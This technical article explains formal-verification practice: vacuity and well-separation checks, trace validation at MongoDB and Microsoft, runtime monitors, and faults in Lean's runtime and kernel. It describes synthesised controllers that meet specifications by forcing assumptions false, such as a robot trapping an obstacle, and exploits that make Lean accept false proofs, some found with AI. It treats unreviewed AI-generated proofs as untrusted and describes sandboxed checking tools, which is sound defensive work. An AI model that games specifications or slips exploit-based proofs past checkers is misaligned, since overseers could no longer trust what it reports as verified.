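A redundancy check finds requirements that follow from the others. For example, if a receipt must come immediately after each refund, a rule that one must come eventually adds nothing. A similar check finds redundant parts within a formula. In (G red) U (not red), replacing G red with "false" gives an equivalent formula, because both mean that red is off now. *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications* (Maoz and Shalom, 2020) found that redundant elements were common in specifications that tools use to build controllers automatically, and that removing them could make the tools much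 faster.

Engineers can also rule out vacuity in advance by adding requirements that a vacuous system would violate, as Barnat and colleagues suggest. For the receipt rule, these are E F refund, which means that a refund occurs on some path, and E F G (not receipt), which means that receipts eventually stop on some path. They are the negations of G (not refund) and G F receipt, the two formulas from the vacuity check.

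Requirements can be consistent and still impossible to guarantee. Suppose the shop requires that every claim eventually leads to a refund and that no refund comes before an identity check. The agent can meet both requirements if the customer sends the necessary documents, but not if the customer never sends them. A realisability check models this as a game between the system and its environment, and tests whether the system can satisfy the requirements whatever the environment does.

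### A robot that keeps the door shut

If the system can win this game, a reactive synthesis tool can turn the winning strategy into a working controller. When the environment can prevent success, engineers usually add an assumption about the environment and ask for a system that satisfies "assumption implies goal". For example, the shop might assume that customers eventually send their documents. However, a system can also satisfy this formula by making the assumption false.

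Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem (2015), in *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans*, describe a robot that has to patrol two rooms with a door between them. The robot can't open the door, so the engineers assume G F open, meaning that the door is open again and again. They also assume that the door never opens while the robot is standing just inside it. In symbols, the second assumption is

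G ((inside and not open) implies X (not open)).

Suppose the robot starts just inside the closed door. If it stays there forever, the second assumption requires the door to stay closed, while the first requires it to open. At least one assumption must be false, so the implication is true and the controller satisfies the formula even though the robot never patrols anything.

In a larger example from Ehlers and colleagues, a tool produces this behaviour. On a 15-by-8 grid, a robot has to visit two places without hitting a moving obstacle, which might be a person. The engineers assume that the obstacle eventually moves away if it is next to the robot for a long time. When the obstacle stands in a corner, the controller often makes the robot trap it there instead of going to its goal. The trapped obstacle can't move away, so the assumption is false.

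Dropping the assumptions doesn't help, because a door that stays shut forever would prevent the patrol. The engineers could allow the door to stay shut while the robot is beside it, but Ehlers and colleagues point out that such exceptions can be numerous and hard to find.

A vacuity check on the finished door controller would show that it meets the specification by blocking the door, which makes the assumption false. The check replaces the goal with "false", and the formula "assumption implies false" is still true on every path, so the goal plays no part. But a controller that blocks the door only in some situations can pass the check, because the goal may still matter on other paths.

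It is therefore better to examine the assumptions before building anything. Uri Klein and Amir Pnueli introduced the term "well-separated" in 2010 for assumptions that the system cannot force the environment to break. One can test for this by replacing the goal with "false" and checking whether "assumption implies false" is realisable. If it is, the system has a strategy that forces the environment to break the assumptions. In the door example, standing still is such a strategy.

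Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, built a tool that shows engineers such a strategy and finds a smallest set of assumptions responsible. For the robot, this set contains both door assumptions, because the controller can force a violation only when both are present. They applied the tool to 79 specifications and found that the problem was common. A failed check means that the formula permits a controller to exploit the weakness, not that every controller will.

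### Stricter definitions of correct behaviour

Another response is to require more than "assumption implies goal". In *Conjoining Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport point out that a system can break its guarantee and still satisfy this formula if the environment later breaks its assumption. For example, an agent that pays a stranger on Monday could satisfy its specification because the bank misses a deadline on Tuesday. Abadi and Lamport therefore require the guarantee to hold for at least one step longer than the assumption, which makes Monday's payment a violation.

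This does not rule out the robot that stands still at the door. Standing still breaks no safety rule, and the requirement to patrol has no deadline, so the robot does not violate it at any particular step. The method that Ehlers and colleagues started from already forbids a system from breaking a safety guarantee before the environment breaks a safety assumption, yet it produced the robot that traps the obstacle.

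Ehlers and colleagues therefore also require the controller to be cooperative. From every state it reaches, there must be some continuation in which both the assumptions and the goals hold. The robot may block the door for a while, but it can't commit itself to staying there forever. Their method has the same order of worst-case running time as the original, singly exponential in the number of basic facts, whereas synthesis for full LTL specifications takes doubly exponential time.

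The cooperative continuation only has to exist in the model. Simulation doesn't preserve claims that some path exists, so the running system may have no such continuation, for example because the door's motor is broken.

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2018) requires the system always to leave the environment able to meet its own repeated obligations, such as opening the door. *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert) builds controllers that never prevent the environment from satisfying an assumption, even where the specification would allow them to. With these definitions, nobody has to anticipate every way the system might block the environment, but any mistakes in the written assumptions and goals remain.

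### A formula that passes every check

Suppose the refund model now includes the payment software's retry, limited to one extra payment. It then has the path

start, identity checked, refund paid, refund paid, receipt sent, closed, closed, …

The receipt rule is true on this path because the one receipt comes after both refunds, but the shop intended each refund to have its own receipt. The rule passes a vacuity check, since refunds happen and the rule depends on the receipt. The label "receipt" counts as covered in a coverage check, because removing it makes the rule false. The rule is also consistent, and the agent can satisfy it whatever the customer does.

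A witness might reveal the mistake if it showed the double payment, but the tool may print the ordinary path with one refund and one receipt, which looks fine. PICK, which has users accept or reject example paths, could find the double payment if one of its candidate formulas required a separate receipt for each refund. Without such a formula, PICK would not need to show users the double payment.

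Sometimes any witness is enough to show a person that the specification is wrong. The Agentproof rule that required approval at some point after deployment would pass a vacuity check in a model where someone approves the software a day after it goes live. The witness would contain "deploy" followed by "approve", and a person reading it could immediately see that the order is wrong. The tool could not detect the error, because neither the model nor the formula records that approval was supposed to come first.

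## How do you check that the verified model matches the running system?

Vacuity and coverage checks compare a formula with a model. They could not have revealed that the shop's payment software resends failed payments, because the model didn't include the retry. To find such a gap, engineers have to compare the model with the running software or machine. A proof about all paths carries over when the model has a matching step for every step of the running system, so engineers need evidence that every step has a match. The strongest evidence comes from deriving the model from the code.

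### Translating the code

A program can translate source code into a logical model by fixed rules, and engineers can prove that these rules preserve the code's behaviour. They do this for each construct in the programming language. For "if A then B, else C", they show that the translation behaves like the original as long as the translations of A, B and C do. Once every construct has such a proof, induction extends the result to whole programs. CompCert, a verified compiler for the language C, has a proof of this kind, as Tolmach and Klaus note in *The proof is in the spec* (2026).

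*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) uses two translators, Aeneas and Hax, on cryptographic code written in the programming language Rust. Both produce definitions for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Aeneas gives every translated function three possible outcomes: it returns a value, fails or never finishes. This keeps details that a person writing a model by hand might lose. For example, Rust code often uses integers that can't be negative, so 3 − 5 has no valid result, and the translation treats it as a failure. But 3 − 5 is 0 in Lean's natural numbers, so a careless modeller who used them could prove things about a program that continues with the wrong number.

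Translators have faults and limits too. According to Klaus and colleagues, an independent analysis found Rust patterns for which Hax's output behaves differently from the original. They therefore used Hax only on simple functions with bounded loops, where they consider it reliable. When a translator couldn't handle a function, they sometimes rewrote the function in a simpler form. A proof about the rewritten function applies to the production code only if both versions behave the same way, so rewriting brings back the possible mismatch that translation is meant to prevent.

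For the refund agent, this method could cover the program that carries out payments, but not the bank or the customers, because the shop has no source code to translate for either.

### Running both on the same inputs

If nobody has proved the translation correct, engineers can run the model and the program on the same inputs and compare the results. This method, called differential testing, works for any model that a computer can execute, including one written by hand. It covers only the inputs tried. If the model and the program differ on one input in a million, 100,000 random tests have about a 90 per cent chance of missing the difference. Tolmach and Klaus point out that if testing exposes a faulty rule in a mechanical translator, correcting the rule also corrects every later translation that uses it.

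For a small enough problem, the model can supply every test input up to a certain size. Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer (2020), in *eXtreme Modelling in Practice*, describe doing this at the database company MongoDB for Realm Sync, which lets people edit data offline and merges their changes later. Suppose a list contains 1, 2, 3. One user changes the third item to 4 while another deletes the second. The deletion moves the third item into second place, so the merge has to adjust the position of the change to get 1, 4. MongoDB had one version of the merging code in C++ and was writing another in Go, and the two had to agree in every case.

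The team copied the C++ merge rules by hand into TLA+, a specification language based on temporal logic. The model checker crashed because merging a swap of two items with a move of one item never finished. The C++ program had the same fault, which extensive randomised testing had missed. The team decided to drop the swap operation. For the other operations, they generated 4,913 tests, each with three users who each make one change to a three-item list. The C++ program passed them all.

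These tests exercised all 86 branches of the merging code. The 36 existing handwritten tests had reached 18 branches, and about eight million random tests had reached 79. The project took one engineer a month. The code suited this method because it was only about 1,000 lines long and always gave the same output for the same input, unlike a language model that samples its words.

### Checking logs against the model

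A group of servers may behave differently on each run, depending on which message arrives first. In trace validation, engineers can record what the servers do during a run and check whether the model allows it.

Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications*, define it with two sets. S contains the finite runs that the model allows, and T contains the runs that fit the log. T may contain many runs, because the log can leave out some facts. The log passes if

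S ∩ T ≠ ∅,

which means that at least one run fits both the model and the log. A model checker can search for such a run by stepping through the model and the log together.

With the retry, the refund agent could produce the log "start, identity checked, refund paid, refund paid, closed". This log fails the check because the four-state model has no step from "refund paid" back to itself. A less detailed log can hide a fault. If the log records only whether the request is open or closed, and the agent pays a stranger without checking their identity, the log reads "open, open, closed". The harmless run "start, identity checked, closed" would produce the same log, so the faulty run passes.

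Detailed logs also make the search faster. One test system was a protocol in which a coordinator tells several databases to save a transaction once all of them are ready. With 16 databases, the model checker examined 91 states when the log recorded everything, and more than half a million when the log recorded only the names of events. The names alone were still enough to reveal a bug in which the coordinator counted "ready" messages without recording who sent them. If one database repeated its message, the coordinator could count it twice and tell the databases to save too early.

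A mismatch doesn't always mean the program is wrong. Cirstea and colleagues found mismatches in every system they tried, including a program in which computers pass round a token to find out whether they have all finished. The program let a computer send a message to itself, which the model forbade for no important reason. Passing the token was one step in the model but two in the log, one for sending and one for receiving. The computers also kept passing the token when they should have stopped, which was a real error. After the team dealt with these mismatches, thousands of logs passed the check.

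### Why MongoDB gave up on traces

Davis and colleagues also tried trace validation on MongoDB's main database server, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code. They started with a 345-line model of how servers learn which changes a majority of them have stored. MongoDB had 423 handwritten tests for this part of the server, and the team hoped to check logs from all of them. After ten weeks they had checked five, along with one randomised test, and only one of the five had passed.

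Recording the logs was the hardest part. A server does many things at once, so it had to lock its data to record a consistent state, and taking locks in the wrong order can make it hang. Solving this took about a month.

The mismatches were also disappointing. One came from a real fault that the team already knew about. The software let a new server count towards the majority while it was still copying the data, before it had stored that data safely. This mismatch appeared four steps into a log of about 2,700, and the rest of the log went unchecked. Other mismatches came from simplifications in the model. For example, the model never had two leading servers at once, but the real system briefly can.

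For each mismatch, the team could correct the program, avoid the behaviour in tests, make the model more realistic or edit the logs. Making the model more realistic increased the number of states from 42,034 to 371,368 and the checking time from 2 seconds to 14 minutes. In the model, a new server copies the whole history of changes, but a real one copies only the recent part, so the team used a script to add the missing entries to the logs. A mistake in that script could have hidden a bug in the server. The team stopped when they realised that the next model would take almost as much work as the first.

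Cirstea and colleagues think that better use of the tools would have avoided some of these problems. MongoDB's engineers could have logged less and let the model checker fill in the missing values. They could also have combined several steps of the model to match one step of the program. Davis and colleagues themselves concluded that logging only what had changed might have taken less effort with little loss.

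### Six bugs at Microsoft

Trace validation was more successful at Microsoft. Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*, applied it to the software behind the cloud service Azure Confidential Ledger. The software keeps copies of one list of transactions on several servers. One server, the elected leader, adds entries and sends them to the others, called followers. An entry counts as committed once a majority of the servers have stored it, and nothing should change or remove it after that.

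The team already had a test program that ran the servers in a fixed order under a single clock, so adding the logging took about a day. Getting most of the logs to match the model took about two engineer-months. They found six serious bugs before any of them affected a customer:

| Fault in the software | Possible result | How the team found it |
|---|---|---|
| Counted votes from old and new groups of servers together | Two leaders at once | 48 hours of model checking on 128 processor cores |
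| Let a new leader commit an earlier leader's entries too soon | Loss of committed entries | Comparing the code with the model |
| Let a leader commit entries after a follower rejected a message | Entries committed without a majority | Trace validation, then random exploration of the model |
| Let a follower delete entries after a delayed message | Loss of committed entries | Trace validation |
| Let a follower confirm entries that might differ from the leader's | Entries committed without a majority | Trace validation |
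| Let a departing server stop responding too early | Permanent standstill | Random exploration of a more realistic model |

The voting fault concerns elections held while one group of servers is replacing another. Suppose five new servers are replacing three old ones. Five votes are a majority of all eight, but they could all come from the new servers. The rule should require a majority in each group, here two of the old servers and three of the new.

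Trace validation led to the third fault in the table indirectly, by revealing a mismatch between the model and the program. When a follower rejected a message, the real leader could lower its record of how much that follower had stored, but the model's leader left the record unchanged. The team changed one line of the model to match the program. Random exploration of the corrected model then produced a 34-state run that broke one of the main safety properties, and a new test reproduced the fault in the real software.

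Existing tests had already triggered the fault in which a follower deletes entries, but they passed because they didn't check for the right thing. Trace validation caught the fault because it compares every logged step with the model. Tests also missed a mistake in the team's first repair for the second fault in the table. The team found that mistake months later, when they explored an improved model.

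The model checker examined about 10⁸ states, while the team's end-to-end tests reached about 10⁴. A model is useful because it covers situations that the tests never reach. But the logs come from the tests, so the evidence that the model matches the software covers only a small fraction of the states the model checker examined.

### Learning an automaton from responses

Engineers may not have the code, for example if another company supplies the payment program. They can still learn an automaton by sending the program inputs and recording its responses. Dana Angluin published the best-known algorithm for this, L*, in 1987. It restarts the program before each sequence of inputs, and treats two sequences as leading to the same state until adding the same further inputs to both produces different responses.

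Suppose the program accepts two commands, "check" and "pay". It refuses "pay" after a restart but pays after "check", so these are different states. If it then refuses a second "pay", it may have returned to its starting state, so the algorithm tries "check" and "pay" again. If the program still refuses to pay, there must be a third state, in which the customer already has the money. If the program instead accepts the second "pay" and every later one, the algorithm finds no difference between the program's behaviour before and after the payment, so "pay" leads back to the same state in the automaton. A tool can compare this automaton with the verified model, which allows one payment per request, and report that they differ on "check, pay, pay".

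L* also requires a way to check whether its automaton is correct. Angluin assumed a teacher who could tell, but in practice engineers run more tests. Passing them proves the automaton correct only if the engineers know a limit on how many states the system has, and the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of states they may have missed. With ten commands and six possible extra states, there are a million sequences of six commands to try from each known state. The tests would probably not catch a program that skipped the check on every thousandth request.

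Davis and colleagues mention a project that inferred a model from a system's behaviour and checked later runs against it. They note that engineers can use an inferred model to detect changes in behaviour, but not to determine what the designers wanted. If the payment program has always paid twice after a lost confirmation, the inferred model includes the double payment as normal behaviour. An engineer would still have to check the model against the shop's rules.

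### Monitoring a physical system

A physical system's surroundings have no source code, and its sensors give only approximate readings. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) therefore leave part of the check until the system is running. They first prove that a model is safe, then derive from it a monitor that tests whether the proof covers each step the system takes.

Their example is a water tank that holds at most m litres. The controller reads the level x at least every T seconds and sets the flow f in litres per second, which is negative when the tank drains. The model allows any flow with

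−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/T.

Even at the highest flow, T seconds add only m − x litres, so the tank never overflows. Now write x⁺ for the level at the next reading, t seconds later. The monitor checks that the flow was within its limits, that 0 ≤ t ≤ T, that neither level is negative, and that

x⁺ = x + f·t.

Suppose the tank holds 10 litres, T is 2 seconds and the level is 9 litres. The highest permitted flow is 0.5 litres per second. The controller sets the flow to 0.2, so after two seconds the level should be 9.4. If the sensor reads 9.6, the last condition fails. The tank hasn't overflowed, but the model has no step that leads to this level, so the proof no longer covers what is happening. Perhaps the valve lets in more water than it should. A monitor that only checked x ≤ 10 would detect the problem only after the tank had overflowed.

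A theorem prover derives these conditions from the formula "the model has a run from the old values to the new ones". It simplifies the formula to plain arithmetic that implies the original. The monitor may therefore reject a change that the model allows, but it never accepts one that the model forbids. If the system starts in a state the proof covers and every pair of consecutive readings passes, the changes together form a run of the model. The proof covers every such run, so the present state is safe.

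With real sensors, the equation almost never holds exactly. Engineers can model the expected errors, for example by allowing the reading to be off by up to a fixed amount, and prove that the controller is safe despite them. This produces fewer false alarms, but the controller has to leave more room at the top of the tank.

The monitor described so far compares readings after the water has moved. Mitsch and Platzer also derive a controller monitor, which checks each command before it reaches the valve and would reject a flow of 0.7 at a level of 9. A third type, the prediction monitor, allows for a limited deviation from the model. If the real flow can exceed the command by up to 0.1, a command of 0.5 could bring the level from 9 to 9 + 2 × 0.6 = 10.2, so the prediction monitor rejects any command above 0.4 at that level. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool that turns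 such models into executable controllers and monitors, which the team tried on robots.

### Putting a number on the difference

Engineers whose test runs come mostly from a simulator may also want to predict how likely the real system is to break a temporal property. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can give such a probability without assuming that the data follow a particular distribution.

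Take the property that the water level stays at or below 10 litres for an hour. In the calibration step, the engineers simulate 199 separate hours with varying demand, record the highest level in each, and sort these peaks from lowest to highest. Suppose the 190th is 9.5 litres. If the next hour comes from the same simulator, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined list. The chance that it is no higher than 9.5 litres is therefore at least 190/200, or 95 per cent. In general, with n calibration runs and a permitted error rate α, the engineers take the peak in place

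k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The next peak is then at or below this value with probability at least 1 − α.

The real tank is not the simulator. Suppose the engineers know that no event is more than δ more likely, or less likely, in reality than in the simulator. (Statisticians call the smallest such δ the total variation distance.) The guarantee then falls to at least 1 − α − δ. With δ = 0.03, it falls from 95 to 92 per cent. To get 95 per cent back, the engineers need 98 per cent in the simulator, so they take a higher place in the list:

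k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α + δ)⌉ = ⌈200 × 0.98⌉ = 196.

If the 196th peak is 9.8 litres, the property still holds with at least 95 per cent probability, but the calculation no longer supports that figure if the peak is 10.1 litres. Even the highest of the 199 peaks gives only 99.5 per cent in the simulator, so 199 runs can't support the 95 per cent figure if δ is above 0.045.

Estimating δ is difficult because simulated runs contain no information about it. The racing car's missing laser readings, for instance, would never have shown up in a simulator that didn't model them. Engineers need real runs, and if they have enough of those, they can calibrate on them directly. The guarantee is also much weaker than a proof. At 95 per cent per hour, the tank could overflow in one hour out of twenty. The percentage is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn, so an unlucky set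 can give a worse result.

### Why passing logs are not enough

Suppose the shop validates 3,000 logs and finds no mismatch. If future requests resemble these, its engineers can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 will produce a mismatch, since a higher rate would probably have shown up already. But a shop with a million requests a year could still have nearly a thousand mismatches. Future requests may also differ from the logged ones, because fraudsters look for unusual cases. Poddey and colleagues point out that the surroundings of vehicles on public roads keep changing after release, so situations can appear that no earlier log contains.

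A bug can stay hidden in a running system for a long time, as the voting fault at Microsoft did. While the fault was present, operators always added or removed servers one at a time, which didn't cause a violation. According to Howard and colleagues, the fault could have surfaced if the operators had changed that habit.

Logs can also pass because the model allows too much. If an engineer adds a step to the model for every mismatch, the model may end up allowing any state to follow any other, and then every log passes. Such a model is no use for verification, because it allows refunds without a check and so fails the refund rule. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines trace validation with model checking, so that a model has to allow the observed runs and still satisfy the safety properties. This catches a careless repair, but not a behaviour that is missing from both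 the model and the logs.

### What to do after a mismatch

The best response depends on whether the monitor detects the problem before or after the action. The payment program can hold a payment that the model doesn't allow for staff to review, but it can't recall money that has already left the account.

A physical system usually switches to a fallback action that engineers have already proved safe, such as closing the tank's inlet. But this proof relies on the same model that the readings have just contradicted. If the inlet valve is stuck open, a command to close it does nothing. Mitsch and Platzer therefore assume a limit on how far the real system can depart from the model. If the limit holds and the prediction monitor approved the last command, the tank is still safe when the mismatch is detected. Without such a limit, their method offers only early detection and an attempt to reduce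 the harm.

The fallback also has to suit the system. A refund can wait until the next day, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its fallback has to keep it flying.

After an alarm, engineers have to decide whether the model or the system was wrong. Mitsch and Platzer take frequent alarms as a sign that the model needs revision. If engineers add the new behaviour to the model, they have to verify the model again.

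## What does a machine-checked proof take for granted?

Comparing logs with the model can reveal a gap between the model and the running system, but it doesn't test the proof. A program checked that proof on a particular operating system and processor, and any of the three could be faulty. A proof's trusted base is the set of components that it assumes, but does not prove, to be correct. People have searched several verified programs for faults after the proofs were finished, and these searches show how much the trusted base matters in practice.

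### From the kernel to the hardware

Suppose the shop writes its payment program in the proof assistant Lean and proves that the program never pays before a check. Lean's elaborator translates what the engineers typed into a small formal language. Tactics, which are programs that look for proofs, build a proof in that language, and a program called the kernel checks every step. The engineers don't have to trust the tactics, because the kernel should reject any bad proof, but they do have to place some trust in the elaborator. Gunton (2026) explains in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that a faulty elaborator couldn't make the kernel accept a contradiction, but it could give the kernel a valid proof of the wrong statement.

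The kernel accepts axioms without proof. Lean has three standard ones, which its manual describes as known to be consistent, and users can declare more. If a new axiom contradicts what Lean can already prove, every statement becomes provable.

The theorem is about a function in Lean's logic, but the shop needs a program that sends money. A compiler turns the function into machine code, and a library called the runtime manages the program's memory and reads files for it. The operating system and the processor carry out the instructions. The theorem covers none of these layers. Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, also runs on them, so a fault in a lower layer can affect which proofs it accepts.

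### A verified program and an unverified runtime

zlib is a widely used library for compressing data. Ten AI agents wrote a version of it in Lean, called lean-zip, and proved it correct without human help. One of the main theorems is that, for any data smaller than a gigabyte and any compression level,

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

A program that left the data unchanged when compressing and decompressing would also satisfy this equation, so lean-zip needs its other proofs, which cover parts of the compression format.

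In April 2026 a programmer tested lean-zip over a weekend, as described in kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The programmer removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude, the AI agent doing the testing, wouldn't give up because the code was verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software many unusual inputs, for about 19 hours. In 105,823,818 runs, the fuzzers found no memory faults in the verified code but exposed two faults elsewhere.

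The first was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes of memory. It calculates this sum with 64-bit numbers, which start again from 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. For the largest possible n,

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which becomes 23.

The runtime then reserves 23 bytes, but the program may read far more, and the excess overwrites other memory. A 156-byte ZIP file with a false size in its header could trigger this. The fault was in every version of Lean 4 up to that time. It couldn't show up in the theorem, because an array in Lean's logic is a sequence of bytes that occupies no memory.

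The second fault was in lean-zip's parser for ZIP archives. If a header gave a size of several exabytes, the parser requested that much memory and crashed. The standard program unzip first compares the stated size with the size of the file. Nobody had proved any theorems about lean-zip's parser, including one that it made this check.

The parser was also written in Lean, and the fuzzers found no memory faults in its own code either. Lean's built-in protections probably explain much of this result. The fuzzing is therefore better evidence that Lean is a safe programming language than it is for the round-trip theorem, which isn't about memory.

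### A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's formal proof of it in Lean is 13 million lines long. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which presents a tiny proof that Lean also marked as checked.

The trick relied on a function that extracts part of a piece of text. Lean has a logical definition of this function for proofs and separate compiled code for running it. The two disagreed when asked for one byte at an enormously high position in the text "a truly marvelous proof":

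- By the logical definition, the result is empty text.
- By the compiled code, the result is the whole text, "a truly marvelous proof".

Together these imply that empty text equals non-empty text. That is a contradiction, so Fermat's Last Theorem follows, and so does its negation.

Lean normally uses only the logical definition in proofs. Because this can be slow, users can tell Lean to run the compiled code and accept the answer as an axiom, for example with a tactic called `native_decide`. The kernel only had to check that the theorem followed from the axioms, and it did this correctly here. The theorem followed because one of the axioms was false.

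The command `#print axioms` reveals this dependence by listing every axiom that a theorem uses, including those used by earlier theorems it relies on. For the "proof" of Fermat's theorem, it printed the three standard axioms and a fourth with "native_decide" in its name. Anyone who knew what that name meant could see that the result depended on the compiler. The editor's check marks don't show this dependence. According to Lean's guidance on validating proofs, they can even appear when an earlier theorem's proof is unfinished, which `#print axioms` would also reveal.

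The Lean team fixed a related memory fault within about three hours of the report and the disagreement itself within five days. An axiom audit would not have protected someone running a verified program. If the shop's payment software had used this function, the audit could have listed only the standard axioms while the compiled program returned the wrong text. Network verifiers that ignore rounding leave a similar gap between the function in the proof and the one that runs.

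### When the kernel is wrong

Kernels can have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar used AI to produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about whole numbers. skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the Lean developers' explanation that the kernel mishandled certain data types whose definitions refer to themselves inside other types. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "false", and the developers wrote a fix within an hour of the report.

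According to the July release notes of Lean (2026), this fault let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem. An axiom audit can't detect such a fault, because the bad proof needs no extra axiom, but running a second, independently written kernel can. One such kernel, nanoda, written in Rust, did not have this fault but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

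Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to find three more ways to prove "false". The developers fixed them in September. Two of the faults were in the kernel and one was in the runtime, according to the release notes of Lean (2026). nanoda also accepted the bad proof for one of the kernel faults. The runtime fault involved a 32-bit counter that tracks how many parts of a program are using an object. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make the counter overflow, corrupt the kernel's memory and get it to accept a false theorem. Kernels that didn't use Lean's runtime were unaffected.

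All three faults required deliberately constructed input, so an honest mathematician was unlikely to trigger them. They matter more when a proof comes from an untrusted source. Lean's guidance puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category.

For such proofs, the guidance recommends a tool called comparator. Someone trustworthy first writes the theorem without a proof. The tool builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, where any malicious code should do no harm, and exports it for checking outside. It then checks whether the statement and all its definitions match the trusted version, whether the proof uses only permitted axioms, and whether the chosen kernels accept it. A simpler tool, lean4checker, replays stored proofs through Lean's own kernel. This catches theorems that a program inserted without a kernel check, but not faults in the kernel.

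Researchers can also verify a kernel. Carneiro wrote Lean4Lean, a separate checker in Lean, and found a soundness bug while proving parts of it correct. Lean now comes with Lean4Lean and two fully verified checkers. A correctness proof for a kernel shows that it follows Lean's rules. If those rules are consistent, Lean can't prove that they are, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Independent kernels are now easy to find. In late November 2026, the Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison run by Lean, listed 36 checkers, counting different versions of the same program separately. It tested them on 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel rejected all 97, while nine other checkers accepted at least one. The official kernel took about 34 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and the fastest checker took about one. Running several checkers therefore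 need not take much processor time. The tests contain only tricks that somebody has already thought of, so a checker that rejects all 97 proofs may still have an undiscovered fault.

### Where the faults were

Two earlier studies also searched verified software for faults, and both found them outside the proved parts. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results, a method called differential testing. They reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested had produced wrong code at some point.

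CompCert, the verified C compiler, miscompiled a test of whether −1 is at most 0 or 1, so the test wrongly came out false. This bug and five like it were in the front end, which reads the source code and had no proof at the time. Two more came from CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The assembler, a separate program, caught the oversized numbers before they could do harm.

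Csmith was designed mainly to find bugs in the middle of a compiler, the part that optimizes code. It found such bugs in all the other compilers but none in CompCert, where proofs covered that part. By early 2011, after six processor-years of testing, it could no longer make CompCert's development version produce wrong code. The absence of bugs is convincing because the tests targeted the verified part.

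*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that keep copies of data on several servers. It found 16 bugs, 11 of them in the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Verdi's server, for example, assumed that a client's request would always arrive in one piece, and crashed when it didn't. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers used a protocol that can duplicate messages, so an old update could arrive twice and overwrite a newer one.

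Two bugs were in specifications. One was in IronFleet's specification, which didn't require the system to carry out each request only once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines so that the server no longer filtered out repeated requests, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers knew of the omission and didn't consider it a bug.

The other three bugs were in the verification tools. One of IronFleet's tools stopped reading the verifier's output after the message that no errors had been found, so it missed the next message, which reported that the prover had crashed. After a crash, the tool would pass any program, even one that asserted "false". The prover did crash, because IronFleet's package included incompatible libraries.

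| Software | Search | Faults found in the proved part | Faults found elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | Six processor-years of random tests | None | 6 in the front end, 2 from the processor description |
| IronFleet, Verdi, Chapar | More than eight months of testing and code review | None in the protocols | 11 in connecting code, 2 in specifications, 3 in tools |
| lean-zip | 19 hours with 16 fuzzers | None | 1 in the runtime, 1 in the archive parser |

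The contrast between these counts is large, but the searches differed in method and effort, so the counts are not failure rates. Fonseca and colleagues note that the components with bugs typically had only a few hundred lines, in systems of 20,000 to 54,000 lines. They had also searched specifically for protocol errors. In four unverified systems, users and developers had reported 12 protocol bugs in a single year. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems were larger and had many more users, but the proofs still seem to have prevented the kind of error they were meant to prevent.

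The results also suggest testing the specifications, tools and connecting code. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for these parts, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

### Extending the proof

Engineers can also extend the proof to cover more of the system. After the Csmith reports, CompCert's main developer added proofs for some of the number-type conversions that had gone wrong. Engineers can instead avoid a component. According to slides from Lean, SampCert's developers, whose verified privacy library Amazon uses, bypass Lean's compiler with their own translator, so they have to trust the translator instead.

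The theorem itself can contain assumptions. Gunton describes a case in SP1 Hypercube, which produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly on a RISC-V processor. Its developers announced Lean proofs for 62 kinds of instruction. One of these, JALR, adds two numbers to get the address of the next instruction, and rounds an odd result down to an even one. SP1 left out the rounding, so given 1,000 and 5, it calculates 1,005 instead of 1,004 and rejects the step because 1,005 is not a multiple of 4.

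The theorem about JALR is still true because it assumes that the unrounded sum is a multiple of 4, so it doesn't cover the case where the rounding matters. A standard set of processor tests exposed the fault. `#print axioms` would not have shown this hypothesis, which is part of the theorem's statement, so someone has to read the statement to find it.

The developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, publish a list of what their proofs assume. Klein (2009) assumed that the compiler, hand-written assembly code, start-up code, cache management and hardware were all correct. On some processors, automatic tools now verify the compiled program against the C code, so users there no longer have to trust the compiler. But seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* still lists the correctness of about 340 lines of assembly code for ARM processors and 1,200 lines of start-up code as assumptions. It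 also lists the assumption that devices with direct access to memory don't overwrite the kernel, so anyone using such a device has to verify its driver too.

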